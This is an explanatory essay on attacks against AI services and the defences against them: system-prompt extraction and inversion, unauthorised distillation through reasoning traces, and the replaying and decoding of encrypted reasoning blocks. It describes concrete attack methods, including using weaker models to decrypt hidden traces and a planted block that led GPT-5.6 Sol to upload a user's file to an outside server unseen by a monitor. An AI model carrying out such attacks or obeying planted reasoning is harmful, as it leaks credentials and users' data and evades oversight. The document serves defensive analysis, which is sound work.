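Extracting a system prompt is usually easier than extracting training text, because the prompt is in the model's context during every request. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) gave known prompts to 11 models and tried to recover them with up to 105 requests per prompt. For GPT-4, they recovered every sentence exactly for 63.3% of prompts, and at least 90% of the tokens for 86.0%. Across the models, the share of prompts with at least 90% of their tokens recovered ranged from 67.9% to 95.2%. Recovering one prompt from GPT-4 cost less than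 $1.

An attacker trying to extract a hidden prompt can't compare the result with the original, and the model may output a plausible but false one. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether different requests produced the same text, since false prompts tend to vary. For most of the models they examined, more than 90% of the prompts that the check marked as reliable were correct.

Operators often respond by adding an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested this on four leading models and found that it reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%. A longer instruction describing known attacks reduced it by 18.4%. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that a similar instruction weakened all the attacks it tested, but none of those attacks was designed to overcome a defence. The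 instruction is worth including because it takes only one line and discourages casual attempts, but operators shouldn't rely on it.

A system prompt can also leak without passing through the model, in which case a filter on the model's answers can't catch it. Open WebUI is a program that gives an organisation's staff a chat page for its models. According to OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), whenever an ordinary user logged in, the program requested a list of models, and the reply included the system prompts administrators had written.

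### Working backwards from ordinary answers

A caller may be able to recover the system prompt without asking for it. The hidden vector that produces the next token depends on all the text before it, including that prompt. If an operator has told the model to talk like a pirate, "Ahoy" becomes a likely reply to "Hello". *Language Model Inversion* (2023) trained a second model to work backwards from the next-token probabilities to the hidden prompt. It considered callers who see all the probabilities, only the top K, the probability of one requested token at a time, or only sampled text.

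*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this by using the probabilities from several consecutive tokens instead of one, since a clue missing from the first word of the answer may appear in the tenth. The method compresses these probabilities for the second model using the low-rank structure described earlier. Its rate of exact prompt recovery was 2 to 3.5 times that of the best earlier methods, in one case rising from 17% to 60%. It also performed well on hidden system messages, which are harder to recover.

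Withholding token scores prevents this form of the attack, but other attacks need only the text of the answers. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes a user who sends many questions to a service and reconstructs its system prompt from the answers. *PTP* (2026) trains a model on reversed text so that it can work backward from an answer and predict the prompt one token at a time. Refusal training offers little protection because every request can be an ordinary question.

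### Moving a permission check out of the prompt

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, advises in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* that operators should not treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Passwords and access keys therefore don't belong in it, although *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) states that many system prompts contain credentials. Credentials can also end up in hidden reasoning. Operators need to check permissions outside the model, in ordinary code that gives the same result every time.

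OWASP gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt states a limit of $5,000 in transactions per day. Suppose a customer has already sent $4,200 today and asks to send another $1,500. If the prompt is the only safeguard, the transfer will go through unless the model accounts for the earlier transfers, adds them up correctly, and refuses even when the customer claims to be a manager with special permission.

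In a safer design, the model can only submit a request to transfer $1,500 to a given account. The bank's server then does the following:

1. It identifies the customer from the login session and ignores anything the model writes about who the customer is.
2. It checks that the session may use the account the money would come from.
3. It looks up the limit and today's total in the bank's database, and calculates that $4,200 + $1,500 = $5,700.
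4. It rejects the transfer because $5,700 exceeds $5,000, and tells the model that $800 remains.

The server has to check the total and record the transfer in a single step. Otherwise, two requests for $800 sent at the same moment could both pass the check. The server also keeps the key to the payment system, so the model never sees it. The same rule applies to reading data, so a request for account details must return only the accounts the logged-in customer may see.

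The prompt can still mention the $5,000 limit, because a customer who reads it gains nothing and the chatbot needs it to explain the limit. To test the design, the bank can give a tester the full prompt and let them send any request the model could send. If the tester can't exceed the limit, a customer who has tricked the model can't either.

Some limits have to stay secret, such as the amount that triggers a fraud review. Even if the prompt omits the number, a caller can work it out from replies that show whether a transfer triggered a review. By halving the range each time, the caller could find a threshold between $0 and $8,192 to the nearest dollar in 13 attempts. The server should give the same reply whether or not a transfer triggers a review, and start any review without revealing it.

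OWASP's rule protects accounts and data, but not the work that went into writing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that many products consist of a prompt and a publicly available model, so anyone who has the prompt can essentially copy the product. The operator of such a product can move its most valuable parts, such as pricing rules or the method for choosing which documents to consult, into code on its own server. Prompt extraction can't reveal that code, though callers can still study its results.

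## How answers and reasoning pass on a model's abilities

In distillation, a *student* model learns from the answers of a *teacher* model. AI companies routinely distil their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of copying Claude this way, but also calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method of making smaller, cheaper models. Distillation is unauthorised when the teacher's provider has not permitted it, though the procedure is the same.

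### From a list of prompts to a trained student

A company that wants a small model to solve school algebra starts by collecting prompts, perhaps 10,000 problems from a public dataset. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to use and how many.

The company sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the responses, paying the same price as any other customer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) puts the cost of 10,000 such queries to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $173.28.

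Next, the company filters the responses. If the problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and a response ends with x = 6, the company discards it, because x is 5. It can run code against tests, and if it can't check an answer, it can ask the question several times and keep the most common answer. A response can still reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes a competition in which more than 5,000 people tried to improve the reasoning of the same open model. The strongest entrants checked their training traces and repaired the ones that didn't work.

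The company then *fine-tunes* the student, which means training an existing model further on new examples. For a prompt x and a response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading the prompt and the tokens before it. If a response has three tokens and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, L is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10. Most of the total comes from the third token, so that is where the student has most to learn.

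The formula requires only the teacher's tokens, not its parameters or probabilities. The tokens carry the probabilities indirectly, because the service drew them at random according to those probabilities. The three-token vocabulary from the first section has probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the company sends the same prompt 1,000 times, the first token will come up about 665 times, the second 245 times and the third 90 times. Averaged over these samples, the student's loss is lowest, at 0.83, when its probabilities match the teacher's. A student that considers all three tokens equally likely has an average loss of 1.10. With access to scores, the student would need fewer queries.

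Some developers follow fine-tuning with *reinforcement learning*. The student attempts each problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This stage can run without the teacher, although a teacher can also judge which answers are better. It works poorly if the student never succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce. Distillation can supply the first successes. The Decoder's *AI study reveals key factors behind LLM's long-term reasoning abilities* reports experiments in which fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning made later reinforcement learning more effective.

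### What students learned from scores and from text

In the comparison of top-K lists and full logits mentioned earlier, Nie and colleagues also trained students on generated text. They made the teacher by fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems with worked solutions. Its accuracy rose from 4.0% to 44.6%, and they treated this gain of 40.6 percentage points as the teacher's private ability. They trained fresh copies of the original model on different types of output from the teacher, with three runs for each type, and calculated what share of this gain each copy achieved.

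| What the student learned from | Accuracy | Share of the ability recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original model) | 4.0% | 0% |
| Wikipedia text, without a teacher | 7.4% | 8% |
| Top-K scores on maths problems | 8.8% | 12% |
| All scores on maths problems | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 answers written by the teacher | 43.0% | 96% |

A student trained on Wikipedia, without the teacher's outputs, recovered 8%, so those outputs contributed even less than the 12% suggests. On the 500 test problems, the two students differed by about seven correct answers.

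The students in the two score rows were trained on the teacher's scores only for the text of the problems, not for worked solutions. The last student was trained on the teacher's solutions, and solving such problems mostly means getting the steps right. A caller who can repeatedly request all the scores and add a token to the text would get both the scores and the solution, and Nie and colleagues treat that kind of access as equivalent to generated text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that scores are poor training material.

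The 96% depends heavily on the setup. Teacher and student began as the same model, so the student had to learn only what a short round of fine-tuning had added to the teacher. That round used about 7,500 public problems, so the ability was not really private. Nie and colleagues describe their setup as close to an upper limit and leave open how much ability passes between models of different sizes or families. In their programming test, a student again reached its teacher's level by learning from generated text, but the teacher solved only 29% of the tasks.

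### What hiding the reasoning costs users

A provider of a reasoning model can return the full trace, a summary, or only the answer. The answer to 3x + 5 = 20 is a single number, while the trace includes the steps of subtracting 5 from both sides and dividing by 3. A student model trained only on the number has to infer the method.

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that customers pay for the tokens in a reasoning trace and need to read them when a model works on its own for a long time. He concedes that the trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that the work is going wrong. If customers can't see the trace, or see only a summary that omits the warning signs, they may not notice a problem until the model has deleted something.

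It is harder to establish how much teaching value a provider protects by hiding the reasoning trace, and the results of two experiments from 2026 seem at first to contradict each other.

### OpenAI's experiment with exact traces

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skills pass from one model to another. The teacher model worked on coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student. One version of the student learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool use that users normally see. The other had access to the exact reasoning traces.

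After fine-tuning, the student with exact traces generally did better. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the exact-trace student led only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation, according to the Spanish news report *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (OKdiario). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes this more favourably, as an advantage that "persisted at higher inference budgets". O'Shei's summary omits the computation condition.

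The *inference budget* is the amount of computation a model may use on a problem when someone runs it, for example the number of tokens it may write. The result may arise because a student model trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens when the budget is small. NVIDIA saw this in its competition, where long traces with correct logic could still fail because they ran out of tokens. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that long reasoning chains make reinforcement learning more effective. If that finding applied here, the advantage of the exact traces should have grown.

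OpenAI concluded that protecting the traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. That is reasonable for the most serious attackers, because someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software may pay for the largest budget. A company that wants to sell a cheap copy cares more about small budgets, where hiding the traces did not weaken its student model in this test.

### Training on reconstructed traces

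Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov asked whether a competitor could do without the real traces by writing substitutes. Their method, Trace Inversion, has three stages:

1. The attacker takes an open reasoning model whose traces anyone can read, collects its traces for 10,000 problems, and has another model shorten each trace to a summary. They then train an *inversion model* to turn a problem, its answer and the summary back into a full trace.
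2. They send different problems to the target and feed its answers and summaries to the inversion model, which writes a trace for each.
3. They fine-tune a student on the written traces and the target's answers.

The inversion model's trace doesn't have to match the real one, as long as it teaches a sound method. In one example, a platoon has two soldiers left over when divided into groups of 7 or of 12, and it needs 82 more soldiers to divide evenly into groups of either size. The inversion model wrote a long trace that found the common multiple, 84, and then checked the answer for platoons of 2, 86 and 170.

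The table shows results for one student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on JEEBench, a set of physics, chemistry and maths problems. The researchers attacked both GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek's R1, an open model whose real traces they could use for comparison. In these rows, the inversion model had learned from a much weaker version of R1.

| What the student learned from | Target: R1 | Target: GPT-5.4 mini |
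|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| The weak model's own traces | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| The target's answers | 21.6% | 27.6% |
| The target's answers and summaries | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Reconstructed traces, no summaries | 29.7% | not reported |
| Reconstructed traces, with summaries | 36.3% | 31.6% |
| The target's real traces | 43.7% | hidden |

With R1 as the target, the real traces raised the student's score by 15.4 points and the reconstructed ones raised it by 8.0. The attacker therefore got about half the benefit without seeing any real reasoning. Without summaries, the gain was only 1.4 points, so the summaries made a large difference when the attacker had only a weak model to learn from.

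The result for GPT-5.4 mini is less impressive than Zhang and colleagues make it sound. They compare the student's score of 31.6% with the 19.7% it scored after training on the weak model's traces, but those traces had made it worse. The 31.6% is only 3.3 points above the student's starting score. On a programming test, the same student fell from 28.9% to 25.6%.

Zhang and colleagues obtained much higher scores when the inversion model learned from R1. The student reached 43.7% with GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and 41.6% without them. But R1's traces, which are free to use, also gave 43.7%, so querying GPT-5.4 mini gained the attacker nothing on this test. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini at these problems. They expect their method to help most when the target is much stronger than any open model the attacker has, and the first column of the table comes closest to that case.

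The attack also works better with more data. When the training traces came from R1, raising the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 increased the student's score from 38.8% to 44.5% on JEEBench and from 67.0% to 80.8% on a set of competition maths problems. Public collections of reasoning problems contain up to 1.2 million examples, so a well-funded competitor could collect far more traces.

These figures also give context for the 96%. R1 scores 87.1% on JEEBench, and even its real traces closed only 26% of the gap between it and the student, because the student was a much smaller model from a different family.

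### Where the two experiments agree

Both teams found that, right after fine-tuning, students had learned more from exact traces than from visible outputs. Their results differ on how useful the summaries are by themselves. OpenAI's student learned enough from them to come out ahead at smaller budgets after reinforcement learning, while Zhang and colleagues' student almost stopped solving problems after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. Zhang and colleagues didn't follow up with reinforcement learning, which might have restored their student's performance. OpenAI's training data also included the teacher's tool use, and the two teams used different tasks.

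Hiding reasoning traces can reduce what a student model learns, as OpenAI says, and still leave enough information to train a useful copy, as Zhang and colleagues say. But OpenAI's comparison probably makes hiding look more effective than it is, because its student learned directly from the summaries users see, while a competitor could first expand those summaries into full traces.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, tested something close to this combination, using data that is easy to obtain from current APIs and then reinforcement learning. They report reasoning gains equal to those from more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden traces, and conclude that a defence is likely to fail if it leaks enough to reconstruct approximate traces. This supports Zhang and colleagues on the limits of hiding traces,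 and it fits OpenAI's finding that reinforcement learning erodes the advantage of exact traces. It remains unclear why this happens. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning have produced conflicting results, which makes it hard to tell why the traces of leading models are valuable.

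Traces may lose value even if providers do nothing. Zhu Wenjia, who is responsible for post-training at ByteDance, expects models to do more of their thinking in forms that people can't read, according to the Chinese news report *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (IT之家, 2026). He argues that this will make distillation less worthwhile. It would also hurt customers who rely on traces to supervise a model.

For now, a short summary seems the best default for most customers. It should focus on what they need to catch mistakes, such as which files the model changed, which assumptions it made and what it failed to check. It can leave out the intermediate steps of a derivation, which a student model needs most. The case for a detailed summary is weaker for a model that only answers maths questions, because customers can often check the answer themselves.

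A provider can test this choice before release. It can run the reconstruction attack on its own model with summaries of different lengths, put each student through reinforcement learning, and compare the students at several inference budgets. It should also give the same summaries to people who are asked to find errors planted in the model's work. If a longer summary doesn't help them find more errors, the provider has little reason to offer it.

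### Changing the text so that it teaches less

A provider could instead keep the reasoning visible but make it poor training data for other models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by adjusting how the teacher model chooses its tokens.

The provider first takes a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and makes a slightly worse copy of it, by moving its parameters a small step in the direction that increases its errors on a set of problems. Tokens that the worse copy finds more likely than the original does are tokens that would push a student in the same bad direction. For each possible next token i, the difference between the two models' log-probabilities, divided by the size of the step, gives a harm score Δᵢ. The teacher then draws its next token from

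pᵢ ∝ exp(ℓᵢ/τ + λΔᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is the teacher's logit, τ is the temperature, and λ sets the strength of the defence. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1, and a λΔ of 1 for the second token only, that token's probability rises from 24.5% to 46.8%. The text should still read naturally, because a token the teacher considers very unlikely stays unlikely unless λ is large.

Antidistillation sampling requires modest extra computation, since the service runs two small models alongside the teacher. The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because the teacher sometimes outputs a different token than it otherwise would. Savani and colleagues compare their method with raising the temperature. In their illustration, a teacher with 72% accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, produced a student with up to 52%. Raising the temperature lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 4 points and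 left the student's largely unchanged. Antidistillation sampling aims to lower the student's accuracy more for the same loss in the teacher's.

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that loss in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* by letting the teacher finish its trace and then having a model rewrite it according to instructions. They report a strong effect on students, while the teacher's performance stayed the same or improved.

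Such defences have performed worse in later tests. *The Distillation Game* (2026) compares passive students, which train on whatever they receive, with adaptive ones, which adjust to the defence. On GSM8K and another maths dataset, the adaptive students recovered substantially more ability from defended teachers than passive tests had suggested. The paper also proposes a defence that needs less computation, which combines the teacher with a stand-in student while generating text. The more computationally demanding defences lost much of their apparent advantage over it when tested against adaptive students. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that looked effective after distillation failed once the student had gone through reinforcement learning, probably because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and can train away bad habits the student picked up from the altered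 text.

Altering traces also doesn't stop Trace Inversion, which doesn't use them and needs only correct answers. A provider can't make "x = 5" much harder to learn from without making it wrong. If the real traces are already hidden, altering them adds no protection against this attack. If they are visible, the people who read them to supervise the model also see the altered version. A provider whose customers depend on traces for oversight should be reluctant to use these methods, even if they don't reduce accuracy.

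RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives for distillation, even if they make distillation much more expensive or the resulting models much worse.

### Watermarks that a student inherits

A watermark may help a provider prove copying later, though it doesn't prevent it. In one common design, the service uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary in half at each position, then adds a small amount to the logits of one half, called the green tokens. If two tokens are equally likely and only one is green, adding 0.4 to its logit raises its probability from 50% to 60%. Readers won't notice the change, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green tokens.

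Ordinary text contains about 50% green tokens. For a text with n tokens, of which g are green, the standard test is

z = (g − n/2) / (√n/2)

A z-score of 4 would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 30,000 texts. If the teacher's text is 60% green, 400 tokens are enough to reach this score, since (240 − 200)/10 = 4. A student trained on this text picks up some of its preference for certain words after others. If the student's own text is 52% green, the provider needs 10,000 tokens, since (5,200 − 5,000)/50 = 4. The provider can collect them by sending ordinary prompts to the suspected copy, without access to the student's scores. It should count repeated phrases only once, because the test assumes independent tokens.

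A stronger watermark is easier to detect but does more damage. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 99%, and the only alternative is a wrong token that the watermark favors. Adding 0.4 to the wrong token's logit raises the chance of an error from 1% to 1.5%, and adding 2 raises it to 7%. One such error could ruin a long calculation or a computer program. Ma and colleagues instead place their watermark in the rewritten trace, after the teacher has finished reasoning. They report reliable detection with essentially no false alarms.

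Such results depend on what the competitor does with the text. A competitor can use another model to reword the answers before training, which removes much of a pattern based on word choice. Trace Inversion replaces the whole trace, so the student sees the teacher's own words only in the answers. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether watermarks survive inversion and the fine-tuning that follows. The provider also can't test a student that the competitor uses only internally.

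Even clear detection of a watermark doesn't prove that the competitor broke any rules. Customers publish a model's answers on websites, and other developers may collect those pages as training data without knowing where the text came from. Their models could then inherit the watermark. To show that a particular company gathered the text through the API, the provider would also need evidence from its account records.

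## Handing hidden reasoning to the client in encrypted form

A provider that hides its model's reasoning traces often can't throw them away, because the model may need them again a few seconds later. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug. The model reasons for 5,000 tokens and then calls for a test, which the developer's program runs. The program sends the result in a new request. Without the trace, the model would have to work out again what it was testing and why.

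Many AI interfaces are *stateless*, which means the provider doesn't keep the conversation and the client sends the whole history with every request. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google made hidden reasoning work with this design by sending the trace to the client as an *encrypted reasoning block*. The client can't read the block but stores it and returns it with the next request. The provider's server then decrypts the block and puts the trace back into the model's input.

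Handing encrypted reasoning to the client saves the provider storage and helps it keep its privacy promises. In its API reference, OpenAI (2025) describes encrypted reasoning as a way to continue a conversation when the customer has turned storage off or belongs to the company's zero data retention programme. A reasoning trace about a customer's source code may repeat parts of that code, so a provider that has promised to keep nothing can't keep the trace.

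### What the encryption guarantees

The standard tool for this job is *authenticated encryption with associated data* (AEAD). To seal a trace P, the server computes

(C, T) = Seal(K, N, A, P)

K is a secret key that only the provider holds. N is a *nonce*, a number that the server uses only once with that key, so that sealing the same trace twice gives different results. A is the *associated data*, such as a version number, which the server protects against changes but doesn't hide. The outputs are the ciphertext C, which looks random to anyone without the key, and the tag T, a short code that only someone with the key can compute.

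To open the block, the server recomputes the tag from K, N, A and C, and rejects the block if the result differs from T. A client that changes a single bit of C therefore gets an error. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts.

An unaltered block passes this check no matter who sends it. Associated data can prevent that, because the server can work out A from the current request instead of reading it from the block. Suppose the server seals a block for account 17 with "account 17" as the associated data. If account 42 sends the same block, the server recomputes the tag with "account 42", gets a different result and rejects the block, without having to store anything.

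### Green's replayed blocks

In May 2026, the cryptographer Matthew Green was setting up a software agent when Claude's interface returned an error about a signature in a "thinking" block. He investigated and published the results as *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. Any change he made to the encrypted data produced an error, as it should. But OpenAI and Anthropic accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in different conversations and even from different accounts. He inferred that each provider probably used one key for all its customers.

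A server can open a block without the model using it, so Green looked for signs that the model was reading the trace. In one conversation, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number. When he sent the block from that conversation in a new one on another account, the answer included the number, although nobody had asked for it. But he could not extract secrets at will, because if he had originally told the model to keep the data from the user, it mostly did so in the new conversation too.

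Green reported the replays to both companies, along with a way to infer a secret from how long a model reasons about it. By his account, OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce his findings, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications but might add a warning to its documentation for application developers. He called that decision fine, except that it relied on developers, but still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

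The replies were understandable, since Green had no working attack. But the fix for accounts required little effort, and by July a coordinated campaign was extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. The campaign's operators "did not break our encryption", according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

### A weaker model as the reader

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, built the attack that Green had been looking for. They took encrypted blocks from strong models, sent them to weaker models from the same provider, and got those models to write out the traces. Any model that receives a block gets the trace decrypted, since it couldn't use it otherwise. Providers train their best models heavily to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, but their cheaper models often have less of this training.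 The weaker model acted as a *decryption oracle*, a system that decrypts messages for people who don't have the key.

In early July 2026, they tested which models could read which blocks. With six models from each provider, there are 30 ways to send a block from one model to another:

| Provider | Models tested | Transfers that worked | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | 25 of 30 | Only Fable 5 could read Fable 5's blocks |
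| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | 15 of 30 | The three older models could read only their own blocks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | 30 of 30 | None |

The restriction worked in only one direction, since Fable 5 could read the other Claude models' blocks. It shows that a provider could already confine a model's blocks in a commercial service. OpenAI's blocks also moved in only one direction between generations, but that didn't protect GPT-5.6 Sol, because the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna is in the same generation and could read Sol's traces.

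A model's supposed copy of a hidden trace might be invented. To check for this, the researchers collected traces for 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. They compared the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported for each answer with the token count of the extracted text, which they measured by sending the text back to the original model as ordinary input. The two counts were close for most problems.

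Matching lengths rule out a short summary, but they don't prove that every word is right. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the wording without the real traces. The better evidence is that some extracted traces contained passwords and personal details found nowhere else in the conversation.

Panfilov and colleagues estimate that the attack could use Haiku 4.5 to decode 10,000 traces of up to 12,000 tokens each for about $720, not counting the cost of generating them. One fixed request worked on Haiku for all the traces in the Codeforces test. GPT-5.6 Luna was harder to attack and required many variations of the request, so refusal training makes a difference even when the server decrypts the block.

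### Secrets in published logs

Developers often publish complete records of their sessions with AI agents, including encrypted blocks of reasoning that they can't read. Someone who can decode these blocks can therefore get hidden reasoning without generating it. Panfilov and colleagues downloaded 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face and decoded 315,320 blocks. Another language model found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in the decoded text.

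These totals overstate the harm, though the privacy risk is real. Many of the personal details came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented person's name, passport number and payment card. In sessions from real users, the researchers found 704 private items, including 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses. Of these, 64 did not appear in the visible chat at all. The other 640 appeared there at least in part, and anyone with the log could have read that much without decrypting anything.

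The 64 hidden items are harder to keep out of published logs, because a careful developer can remove every visible secret and still publish them. Asking the agent to remove the secrets can make the leak worse. In one published session, a user wanted a project's API keys removed, and the model listed the keys in its hidden reasoning while deciding what to delete. The only safe way to publish such a log is to remove the encrypted reasoning blocks.

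Attackers can also use blocks to plant instructions. In a test by the same researchers, o4-mini reasoned about an instruction to back up presentations to an outside server. The researchers put the resulting block in a new conversation and asked GPT-5.6 Sol for a script that adds a closing slide to a presentation. The script added the slide and uploaded the file to the outside server. The same thing could have happened to anyone who resumed a stranger's published session, and a monitor that read only the visible text would have missed it. The tag proved only that the provider's model had written the trace, not that it had done so in this conversation.

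### What similarities with open models do not prove

With real traces, the researchers could look for signs that other companies had trained on them. They tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 30 difficult exam questions. For each question, they started Kimi's reasoning with the first 1% of Opus 4.8's trace and let Kimi write the rest of the reasoning and the answer itself. They then measured how many words and short phrases Kimi's answer shared with the start of Opus's answer.

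The overlap rose from 0.160 to 0.305 on science and maths questions, and from 0.203 to 0.289 on the others. It rose on 29 of the 30 questions. Inkling, another open-weight model, showed no comparable change after the same treatment. Starting Kimi's reasoning with a piece of Inkling's trace didn't have a significant effect either, so Kimi doesn't simply adopt the style of any text it receives.

The result suggests an unusual similarity between Kimi and Opus, but Panfilov and colleagues say it can't establish distillation. They tested few questions, used imperfectly extracted traces, and didn't control how other companies ran the models. As with an inherited watermark, even firm proof that Kimi learned from Claude's text wouldn't show how Moonshot obtained that text or whether it used encrypted blocks. Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation.

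### Four ways to restrict a block

Consider a block that account 17 received in conversation 5 from a provider's large model, after the user had asked it to find a bug. Under the original design, the server would open this block for anyone. The provider can add four restrictions by including more facts about the original request in the associated data:

| The server binds the block to | Replay that this stops | Useful function that it breaks |
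|---|---|---|
| The account | A stranger sends a block from a published log | Resuming a colleague's or a stranger's session |
| The conversation | The owner moves the block to a new conversation | Reusing earlier reasoning in a new conversation |
| The model | A less protected model receives the block | Switching to a cheaper model, or rerouting requests when a model is busy |
| The preceding messages | The owner changes what came before the block | Shortening old results, summarising old messages, or correcting an instruction |

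Binding encrypted blocks to the account protects people whose logs are public and stops strangers from planting blocks. A provider could instead bind them to the organisation, so that colleagues can still share sessions. An application that serves thousands of people through one API account needs a separate identifier for each of them, or they will still be able to replay one another's blocks. None of these measures hinders a competitor that generates traces in its own account and decodes them there.

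The conversation is harder to check because a stateless server has only the information the client sends. If the client labels a request "conversation 5" but replaces all the messages, the server has no record to compare them with. A conversation number is therefore weak protection unless the server stores something about the conversation or checks the messages themselves.

If only the original model could open a block, customers would lose the reasoning in every unfinished conversation whenever they upgraded. The provider can avoid this by giving each model a protection level based on how well it resists extraction. Suppose the large model and a new small model are both at level 3, and an old small model is at level 1. The provider can require level 3 to open the large model's blocks, so customers keep the reasoning if they switch to the new small model but not if they switch to the old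 one.

The server binds the block to the preceding messages by including their *hash* in the associated data. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes completely with any edit. When the client returns the block, the server hashes the messages before it, and the tag fails if even one spelling mistake has been corrected. This prevents an attacker from placing the block in an invented conversation designed to make disclosure seem acceptable.

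Even with all four restrictions, account 17 can return the block to the large model in conversation 5 with every earlier message unchanged and add a new message asking for the reasoning. The server has to open the block, because an honest customer's next request looks the same up to the new message. Whether the trace leaks depends on the model's refusal training and on filters that check its answer. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning can never be more than "semi-hidden".

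### Allowing edits without allowing replays

Appendix A of the paper proposes a compromise that keeps some of the useful functions. Each block's associated data depends on the user, the session and the block immediately before it. With rₙ for the reasoning in block n and aₙ₊₁ for the value attached to the next block, the formula is

aₙ₊₁ = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(rₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

where H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data together, and the salts are extra values mixed into the hashes. If someone takes the third block from a published session and sends it alone, the server can't reproduce a₃ without the second block, so it rejects the request. As printed, the formula covers the reasoning and not the visible messages, so a provider that wants to detect an edited question would have to include those as well.

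When a conversation nears the model's length limit, the client may use *compaction*, which replaces the older part with a summary, removing links from the chain. To handle this, the appendix suggests storing the hashes in a *Merkle tree*. With four blocks, the server hashes each one, combines the hashes in pairs, and combines the two results into a single root. If the client later deletes the first two blocks but keeps their combined hash, the server can still calculate the root from that hash and the last two blocks. The provider has to store only one 32-byte root per conversation, or 32 gigabytes for a billion conversations.

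Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still replay a whole conversation in order, but argue that needing the full session makes large-scale extraction much more expensive. That is true for long agent sessions, but a competitor who wants reasoning traces for maths problems can ask one question per conversation. Replaying the full session then means resending only one question and one encrypted block.

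The design in the appendix also lets customers switch to a cheaper model partway through a session. A competitor could ask the strong model a question and then switch to a weak one that discloses the trace. Elsewhere, the paper recommends rejecting every block that came from a different model version, which would prevent this but also rule out switching. Requiring a certain protection level seems better than allowing all switching or none.

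Another goal in the appendix is that the server never accepts the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break ordinary conversations, because a stateless client resends the whole history, including the old blocks, with every request. It would also prevent a customer whose connection dropped from trying again. The server would have to issue replacement blocks after each turn and keep a list of used ones.

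New restrictions come too late for blocks that are already public. The appendix recommends replacing every old key and refusing to decrypt anything encrypted with one. This makes the published blocks useless, but it also discards the reasoning in customers' saved sessions. The appendix therefore suggests a transition period in which customers can exchange a session's old blocks for new ones by proving that they own the session. During this period, the provider should accept old blocks only for the exchange, because the published ones remain readable if it keeps accepting old blocks from everyone.

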